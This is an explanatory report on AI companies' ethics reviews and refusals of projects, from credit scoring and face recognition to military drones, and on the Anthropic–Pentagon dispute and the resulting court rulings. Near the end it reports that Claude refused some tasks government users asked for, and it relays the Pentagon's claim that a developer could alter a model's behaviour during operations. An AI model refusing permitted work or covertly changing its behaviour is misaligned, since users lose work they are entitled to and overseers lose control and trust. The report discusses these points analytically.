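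This argument differs from the one Google made in 2024, when it moved teams into DeepMind to put them near the models. Both are reasonable, since a reviewer benefits from being close to the engineers and from working with other reviewers. But the staff's concern about access resembles Google's earlier reasoning.

Putting the team in global affairs also creates a conflict of interest. The division's lobbyists have an interest in persuading governments that Google handles AI responsibly, while the team may find evidence that it does not. Blueprint for Free Speech reports fears about the team's independence, but no case in which Google suppressed a finding. The connection goes back to 2018, when Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, announced Google's review structure. Since the team mainly did testing and research, the move probably matters more for model releases than for decisions about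 customers' deals.

### Can an internal panel be independent?

All of these panels consist mainly of the company's employees, who depend on it for their pay and promotion. Google Cloud chose members from different parts of Google, some with a background in philosophy, ethics or social science. This makes it more likely that somebody will notice a harm the engineers missed, but the members still share an interest in the company's success.

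The panels can stop projects. Claims Journal describes cases in which Google and IBM turned down customers, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy certain applications. It is less clear whether a panel could stop a deal the chief executive badly wanted. At Google, the reviewers had the least power over some of the most important decisions, because the cases that affected the most products went to a council that included business leaders.

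Few refusals become public. The vetoes reported in Claims Journal became known only because executives described them to a reporter. Microsoft's breakdown of its 450 recent cases shows what share involved agents, custom work and two industries, but not what share ended in refusal.

Frey defends this secrecy by arguing that publishing every decision would break Google's privacy commitments and that no decision would please everyone. Google instead tries to explain how it decides. The privacy concern is fair, because a bank would not want its competitors to read about a product it had failed to get built. But a company could publish the number of refusals and a short reason for each without naming the customer.

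A panel's reasons for refusing projects would be more useful than the number it refuses. A panel that refuses two projects in a hundred might be lenient, or it might be known to be so strict that sales staff no longer bring it doubtful deals. Outsiders could begin to tell which is true if they knew what the two refused projects were and which similar ones the panel had approved.

Rights activists told Reuters that companies alone should not make decisions with such wide consequences for society, and that competition limits how open an internal committee can be. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said that truly transparent and independent committees could be the best solution, but considered them unrealistic and preferred external oversight.

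The companies replied that acting responsibly was in their financial interest, and that they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible enough to keep up with innovation. The financial argument works best for products that the public can see. If a face recognition service makes racist mistakes, journalists can test it and customers may leave. The argument is much weaker for a classified contract, where people harmed by a mistake may never learn which company's model was involved. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, wanted rules that applied to every vendor, because a company asked to give up profits for society's benefit will bring up its shareholders and competitors.

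In March 2019 Walker announced an independent council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review Google's AI work. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reports that critics immediately objected to some of its members. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it. Google's reviewers have since consulted outside experts on particular projects, such as a global map of land cover, but Google chooses the experts and makes the final decision.

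## How have companies weighed benefit, harm and revenue in known cases?

AI companies are known to have refused or restricted projects ranging from credit scoring to erotic chat. The ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM described many of the older examples to Reuters in 2021. They gave the reviewers' arguments but no estimates of benefit or harm, and only occasionally said how much money was involved.

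### Credit scoring at Google Cloud

In September 2020, a financial services company asked Google Cloud for an AI system to judge people's creditworthiness. The company thought AI could do this better than other methods. Google Cloud already had Deutsche Bank and HSBC as clients. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it, according to Claims Journal.

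Google Cloud's deal committee voted unanimously against the credit project in October. A credit model learns from past lending. If banks used to turn away Black applicants who would have repaid, their records contain few examples of such people repaying, and the model may keep turning them away. The committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. It then stopped accepting such deals, but told the sales team that Google Cloud still hoped to develop credit products once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

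Google also wanted to increase "financial inclusion", meaning access to loans and accounts for people whom banks leave out. A better model might have done that, and the customer's existing methods may have been biased too. Claims Journal doesn't mention anyone comparing the proposed system with those methods. Without that comparison, a committee can't tell whether its refusal protects applicants or leaves them with a worse method.

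Google's refusal covered custom work. A lender could now try something similar with a general-purpose model, under human supervision, without asking Google to build anything.

### Emotions, voices and fevers

Google's limits on emotion recognition had more to do with whether the technology worked. In 2020 its executive council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. In 2021 Google Cloud's product committee reviewed a 2015 tool that sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The committee blocked plans to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, and considered replacing the tool with one that would report a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

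Google Cloud turned down a customer who wanted to use support-line callers' breathing and tone of voice to measure their stress. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, reports that Google feared racial or ethnic bias. Google was also wary of software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment, although it could prevent injuries. Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud, asked whether managers might use it to obstruct a union, or a repressive government might use it to track dissidents.

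Microsoft spent more than two years deciding what to do with software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. The software could restore speech to people who had lost it, but also fake statements by politicians. Microsoft held back full sales during the review, then fully released the product in February 2021 on the conditions that customers prove the speaker's consent and that specially trained staff approve each purchase.

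Microsoft has since added detail to the conditions. Under the April 2025 version of its code of conduct, an app that offers voice cloning to the public must have users read a fresh script aloud and must not accept old recordings. This rule makes it hard to clone a politician's voice from a recorded speech. It also shuts out people who have already lost their voice and have only old recordings, though they are among those the technology could help most.

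Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board declined because manual checks would do the job less intrusively, without keeping photographs for an AI database. Claims Journal doesn't give the value of the deal. The board's reasoning is useful because it compared the system with the next best alternative. Detecting fevers in a pandemic is very valuable, but the benefit of using face recognition was only its improvement over a person with a thermometer.

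### Police face recognition since 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all withdrew from some police work in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Activists and researchers feared that face recognition made more mistakes with women and people of colour, and that police would use it to target Black and Latino neighbourhoods (Fortune, 2020). The main accounts of the withdrawals do not include figures for the revenue the companies gave up.

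#### IBM

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" face recognition. Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a system that will match faces as well as fingerprints, first for immigration officials and later for the police. Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the system searches for one face among many in a database. IBM had said in September 2020 that this type of face recognition was the most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

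IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which it would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. Searching a police database does differ from scanning a street. But IBM's promise ruled out the standard product and still allowed custom ones, which is unusual because other companies scrutinise custom work more closely. According to Biometric Update, the contract runs for five years and the Home Office can extend it by three, so IBM could be doing this work until 2031.

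#### Amazon

Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition software for a year, hoping Congress would pass rules in that time, and in May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. It had first announced a pause on "police use" without qualification. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that, according to archived copies of Amazon's terms, the pause was limited to criminal investigations by 26 June 2020.

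AWS, Amazon's cloud division, kept the moratorium when it updated its terms in May 2026. Police departments may not use Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. But the same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that do compare faces in such investigations, such as training their staff and telling the public about the practice. This suggests that the moratorium does not cover every such agency. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon said that many of the software's features do not involve faces and that nothing suggested a violation, but it did not say whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies.

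A former employee, Charles Forrest, has accused Amazon of breaking its promise by selling Rekognition to British police. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denies this and that nobody had yet verified the documents from Forrest's case.

The moratorium also does not cover armies. According to leaked documents, an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to analyze with Rekognition. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* cautions that the documents do not show that the software determined any arrest. AWS said it could not see its customers' workloads. After the Guardian reported on the photographs, a group of Amazon workers started a petition to end sales of face recognition to Israel (Saunders, 2026, *Amazon Worker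 Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*). Microsoft, by contrast, cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services in 2025.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft said in 2020 that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law regulated it. Its 2025 code still forbids face recognition "by or for" state and local police in the United States. This rule is broader than Amazon's, which covers only criminal investigations, but neither covers federal agencies. Microsoft has also barred police worldwide from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras worn on patrol, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

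Amazon and Microsoft both said they were waiting for legislation. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems. In September 2026, more than six years after the two companies began waiting, lawmakers were reintroducing the bill.

### OpenAI's adult mode

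In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and, when people objected, replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, then postponed it to early 2026. In March it delayed the feature again to work on things that mattered to more users, such as ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

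Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, describes several problems. OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for under-18s, it would treat one in ten of them as adults. Models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out. Advisers warned that users could become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and one spoke of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

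Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggested this may have been the decisive objection. If so, OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and money, because both were reasons to stop. The case shows little about what OpenAI would have done if it had expected the feature to double its revenue.

OpenAI said it would study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to launch an adult-content feature. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). But OpenAI's usage policy does not rule out erotic material in general, so the company has postponed the feature without committing never to launch it.

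### Google and the drone swarms

Google's stated reason for leaving the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February 2026 differed from the one its internal records suggest. The Pentagon was offering up to $100 million for software that would let one person command many drones in plain language. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* explains that an operator could guide only one drone at the time, and that the Pentagon wanted one interface for vehicles in the air, on land and in water. The drones had to cope with poor connections and follow conditional orders, such as holding position to save battery unless a threat crossed a certain line. Two military bodies ran the contest: the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

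Google's proposal was among the successful ones. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was pulling out. Records that Bloomberg saw point to an internal ethics review as the reason, while Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reproduces the report at greater length, includes a third explanation from a Google spokesperson, who said the company had "decided not to pursue a bid" so that it could concentrate on work where its models were most effective. This is odd, since Google had already submitted a bid and advanced. The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review.

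The reported records do not include the review's conclusion, and the review may not have caused the decision. Both reasons could also be true, since reviewers might have asked for safeguards that needed more engineers than the prize justified. Or Google may have wanted a reason that would not offend the Pentagon, which was then arguing with Anthropic over limits on military AI. Google did not publicly claim credit for an ethical refusal, though companies often do.

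Staff pressure probably does not explain Google's withdrawal. SlashGear writes that Google withdrew after hundreds of its AI researchers had signed an open letter against military use, but the letter Bloomberg describes went to Sundar Pichai in late April, more than two months after the withdrawal. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed that Google dropped it.

The Pentagon picked OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, among other companies, to compete in the drone swarm contest. Anthropic applied but was not selected. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), it made its proposal during its negotiations over red lines for military use. Anthropic had judged that the proposal did not cross its red line on fully autonomous weapons. Google left the contest, even though its stated limit, on autonomous weapons without appropriate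 human oversight, is no stricter than Anthropic's.

The Next Web notes that Google's exit became public on the same day as reports of its classified agreement with the Pentagon. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to Google's models did not extend to developing custom ones for it. This distinction may best explain why Google accepted one deal and left the other, because the drone software would have been custom work for a known military purpose. The amounts of money are consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that Google chose the more valuable deal. BGR puts Google's Pentagon contract at $200 million, whereas the $100 million was the prize for the whole contest.

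### A worked example

No company has published the calculations behind a refusal. The following numbers are invented, only to show how a balancing test works and how easily its result can change.

Suppose a developer is considering a custom credit-scoring system. The project passes if B > k·p·H, where B is the benefit to borrowers and the lender beyond what existing methods provide, H is the harm if the system discriminates, p is the probability that it does, and k is the factor by which benefits must exceed expected harm.

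The reviewers put the benefit (B) at $10 million, the harm (H) at $40 million and the probability of harm (p) at 10%. They require the benefit to be at least twice the expected harm, so k is 2. Twice the expected harm is 2 × 0.10 × $40 million, or $8 million, so the project passes. It would fail if p were above 12.5%, the point at which twice the expected harm equals the benefit.

The reviewers can't know p to within a few percentage points. Suppose half of them believe it is 5% and the other half 25%. The average is 15%, which raises the right-hand side to $12 million, and the project fails. Someone who remembers only that "10% seemed reasonable" would have approved it. A cautious reviewer could use 25%, which would require a benefit of more than $20 million.

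Counting the developer's own revenue can reverse the decision again. If the lender pays $5 million for the system and the developer adds this to B, the left-hand side rises to $15 million and the project passes. But the lender pays that $5 million out of its gain from the system, which B already includes, so adding the payment counts the same benefit twice. It also lets a developer justify more harm to borrowers by charging the lender more.

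Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a competitor will build an identical system if the developer refuses. The developer's decision then affects only a tenth of the expected harm and a tenth of the expected benefit. Both shrink by the same proportion, so the result of the test doesn't change.

| Assumptions (amounts in $ millions) | Benefit counted | k·p·H | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 10% | 10 | 8 | Pass |
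| p is 15% | 10 | 12 | Fail |
| p is 15%, and revenue counts as a benefit | 15 | 12 | Pass |
| p is 15%, and a competitor is 90% likely to build the same system | 1 | 1.2 | Fail |
| p is 15%, with both the revenue and the competitor | 6 | 1.2 | Pass |

The last row is the most worrying. The competitor would probably do the job if the developer refused, so the developer's choice has little effect on the project's harms or its benefits other than revenue. The developer still earns its $5 million only if it takes the job, so revenue makes up nearly all of the benefit counted, and almost any project will pass. If the competitor is certain to step in, revenue is the only factor left in the calculation.

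### Will someone else build it?

The argument that a competitor will do the work anyway is often correct. The Pentagon still had OpenAI, Palantir and xAI after Google left its contest. When OpenAI gave up its plan to offer sexual content, people who wanted it from a chatbot could already use Grok's "Spicy" mode, according to TechSpot. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its cumbersome contracting. A company that refuses military work should therefore expect others to want it, though they may be less capable of doing it.

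The argument is strongest when the replacement would be worse. In the credit example, a careless competitor's system might have a 25% chance of discriminating and an expected harm of $10 million, compared with 15% and $6 million for the developer's. Taking the job would reduce borrowers' expected harm by $4 million, but only if it kept the competitor out. If the lender bought both systems, or another lender bought the competitor's, the developer would have added to the harm. If the competitor were more careful, with a 5% chance of discriminating, refusing would be better for borrowers.

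Besides passing a contract to a competitor, refusal may also delay a harmful product, raise its price, or encourage other companies to refuse. Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM's June 2020 announcement with their own within days, so a police department that wanted face recognition lost three large suppliers almost at once. If each company had assumed that the other two would keep selling, all three could have decided that withdrawing was pointless and stayed in the market.

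There is also a moral objection. A person who forges a document is responsible for the forgery even if someone else would have forged it otherwise. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences may not accept this, but most people hold themselves responsible for what they do, not just for the difference it makes. A company that describes its limits as principles presumably agrees.

Refusal also does less harm to society when other companies can do the same work. If three capable companies are ready to build the Pentagon's drone software, soldiers lose little when Google declines. A developer therefore contradicts itself if it argues both that refusing is futile because others will step in and that refusing would leave the country undefended.

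### When harm has outweighed revenue

Companies in these cases were more willing to approve a project when they could separate its good uses from its bad ones. Microsoft released its voice software because it could ask for proof of a speaker's consent. Google had no comparable way to remove the effects of past discrimination from lending data, and OpenAI could not reliably tell adults from children, so both held back. The size of the possible harm seems to have mattered less than whether anyone knew how to control it, since Microsoft released its software even though a convincing fake of a politician could do enormous damage.

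Many of the refusals were postponements. Google Cloud was waiting for better research on bias, Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for Congress to act, and OpenAI was waiting for studies of its users. A company finds it easier to give up revenue when it can tell its sales staff and investors that the money may come later. Representative Bill Foster predicted in 2021 that technology companies might stay out of some sensitive areas until there were "clear rules of road". A postponement can still last a long time, as Amazon's has, though it was announced as a one-year pause.

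The revenue that companies gave up was also mostly modest or hypothetical. Google had no foothold in AI credit scoring, OpenAI's investors expected little from erotica, and the drone prize was small by Google's standards. IBM returned to face matching when a large contract came up, although it maintains that this was consistent with its promise. The police withdrawals may be an exception, but outsiders cannot tell without revenue figures. These cases therefore give little evidence that a developer will refuse an application when refusing would seriously hurt its business.

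### Why the known cases may mislead

Known refusals are a selected sample. The executives who told Reuters about the credit-scoring, emotion, voice and fever cases had reason to pick decisions that made their committees look thoughtful, and little reason to mention any harmful project those committees had approved. Executives would also find refusals easier to discuss than approvals, because an approved customer may object to the publicity.

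The leaked cases seem less clear-cut. Bloomberg reported that the official reason for leaving the drone contest omitted the ethics review, and that some employees wanted to stay in. The Financial Times reported that some investors doubted adult mode would make enough money. In Google's own account of its credit scoring decision, the committee unanimously gave up a potentially huge market on principle. Commercial doubts may have played a part there too, but a company has no reason to volunteer them.

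The public record can also leave out refusals. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest stayed secret for more than two months, and might have remained secret if nobody had shown Bloomberg the records. Other companies may have turned down military or police work just as quietly, to avoid annoying a customer they hoped to keep. The public cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers refuse. There are about a dozen, while Microsoft alone has reviewed many hundreds of sensitive uses.

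## What happened when Anthropic refused two military uses?

Most refusals stay private, but Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 led to two lawsuits, and the government had to file internal memos and three months of emails in court. These documents show that the Pentagon had been a satisfied customer. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, it agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

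Anthropic had prohibited two uses all along, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not identify any supply chain risk from Anthropic until 2 March 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced three days earlier that the company was such a risk.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

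In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss making Claude available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. The clause would have let the government, and the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors, use Claude for anything the law permits, whatever Anthropic's usage policy said. Anthropic kept its two red lines. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

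On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared in a memorandum section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic's two restrictions, which had not changed, now conflicted with the Pentagon's rules for all its AI suppliers.

The argument also became public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports described the negotiations and quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

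Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. The government has not disputed Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which can bar a company from defence contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

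Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had a different reason for each red line. It refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

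This reason depends on the state of the technology, so Anthropic could drop the restriction if its models became reliable enough. People can also disagree about who should judge reliability. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, but the Pentagon tests each new version on prompts that resemble its real work and knows far more about the conditions in which a weapon would operate.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly because it believed AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. For example, an analyst may lawfully read what people post in public, but can read only so many posts a day. A model could read everybody's posts and compile a file on each person, and a law written with human analysts in mind might not forbid it. Anthropic also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

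Better models would not remove this objection and would probably strengthen it. A promise to obey the law does not answer it either, because Anthropic objected that the law allows too much. The surveillance red line was therefore especially hard to reconcile with an "all lawful uses" clause.

Anthropic said that giving up the two limits would also "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

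### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon objected mainly that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. On this view, Congress, the courts and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and a company that adds its own limits takes part of that decision from them. Hegseth made this argument at the meeting and again in public three days later.

Michael thought Anthropic had explicitly asked for such a veto. He recalled a negotiation on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The California court described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and Anthropic may well have meant it as a concession. But an officer in the middle of an attack would be unlikely to want to call a software company for permission. Anthropic says it never sought control over operations beyond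 its two usage restrictions, and the court found no evidence that it had.

The second objection arose from an operation abroad. An Anthropic executive, whom the government has not named, made a comment to a vendor of military support software about Claude's use in the operation. Michael took the comment as questioning whether that use was proper. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use. The majority thought this dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

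The California court took the incident less seriously. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. The comment is weak evidence that the company would interfere, though a commander might still remember it when planning the next operation.

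Michael set out a third objection in a memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. By the end of March Michael had stopped making the claim. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

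This later argument is more plausible, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and a customer may have trouble finding a restriction that takes effect only in rare situations. However, the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose workings people cannot fully inspect, so the difference between Anthropic and other developers was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic.

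### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network, Truth Social. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

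A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade anyone who does business with the US military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' questions.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration later told its teams to pause any work that relied on Anthropic's models.

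The Pentagon produced the formal justification afterwards. Michael's memo was dated the next business day, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and write the ban into their supplier contracts.

Michael was still trying to reach a deal. He had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in his memo two days earlier, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

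### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed after a 2010 report on foreign attacks on military networks, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to federal agencies more generally. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the first designation unprecedented.

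Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had sent all challenges under the 2018 law straight to the D.C. Circuit. Its other claims, including those against the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with it, went to the federal district court in San Francisco. The two laws differ as follows:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
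| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
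| Court | District court | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws allow an exclusion only if it is necessary to protect national security and "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

The courts disagreed from the start. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation until the case was decided. The administration then removed its labels from Anthropic and let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

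On 8 April a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during an active war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness". The panel decided only who should bear the risk while the case went on, and it agreed to hear the case quickly.

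### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. Most importantly, she held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Under the test that applies in California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without it.

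Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk grew because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had caused no alarm for two years, and the government threatened to designate the company only after the dispute had reached the newspapers.

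The judge also thought the government's conduct did not fit its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. It would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to provide battlefield software, though a government could conceivably need a supplier it distrusts. The breadth of the orders was even harder to explain, because good reason to worry about Claude in the Pentagon's own systems, if there was any, would not require the Treasury to stop using it or an airline to stop buying it.

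Lin's other holdings concerned procedure and the limits of the law:

- **Due process:** the government should have told Anthropic about its concerns and heard its reply before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off during an operation.
- **The definition:** section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks on a system. A company that openly insists on a contract term is not "an adversary" who may sabotage it.
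- **The required steps:** Hegseth did not explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the Pentagon's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.
- **The ban on doing business with Anthropic:** Hegseth had no legal authority for it. The government conceded this but had never withdrawn the ban.

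Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. The ruling also does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the Pentagon may choose another supplier through the ordinary rules. The case was therefore about how far the government may go beyond declining to do business with a company.

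The government argued that the ordinary rules would not have been enough because Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The government's point has some merit, since Palantir and others had built Claude into their products, and the rule Lin quoted exempts off-the-shelf products, which might include the commercial version of Claude. But the Pentagon could have tried to address the subcontractor problem in its contracts with Palantir without calling Anthropic an adversary.

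### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk of the kind section 4713 covers.

Their reasoning began with Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Together with the dispute over the operation abroad, these refusals gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would do its job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges had expressed the same concern at oral arguments on 19 May. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

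The argument is reasonable, since an army needs equipment that works on command. But the evidence is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. Lin discussed only one incident of refused prompts, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the version of Claude for national security customers. All large language models are also unpredictable, including those that the Pentagon would use instead.

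#### "An adversary" or "any person"

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin could decide the issue on the word "adversary" alone, because it is hard to apply to an American company that the Pentagon was still trying to sign up. Section 4713 uses the words "any person", so the D.C. Circuit did not need to decide whether Anthropic was hostile.

The meaning of "otherwise manipulate" also matters. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. On that reading, "manipulate" would mean something like sabotage, and restrictions that a company openly announces would not count. If the word has its everyday meaning, a company could manipulate a product's design just by training it to refuse some tasks. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on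 a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, whereas Congress's own words point to different threats.

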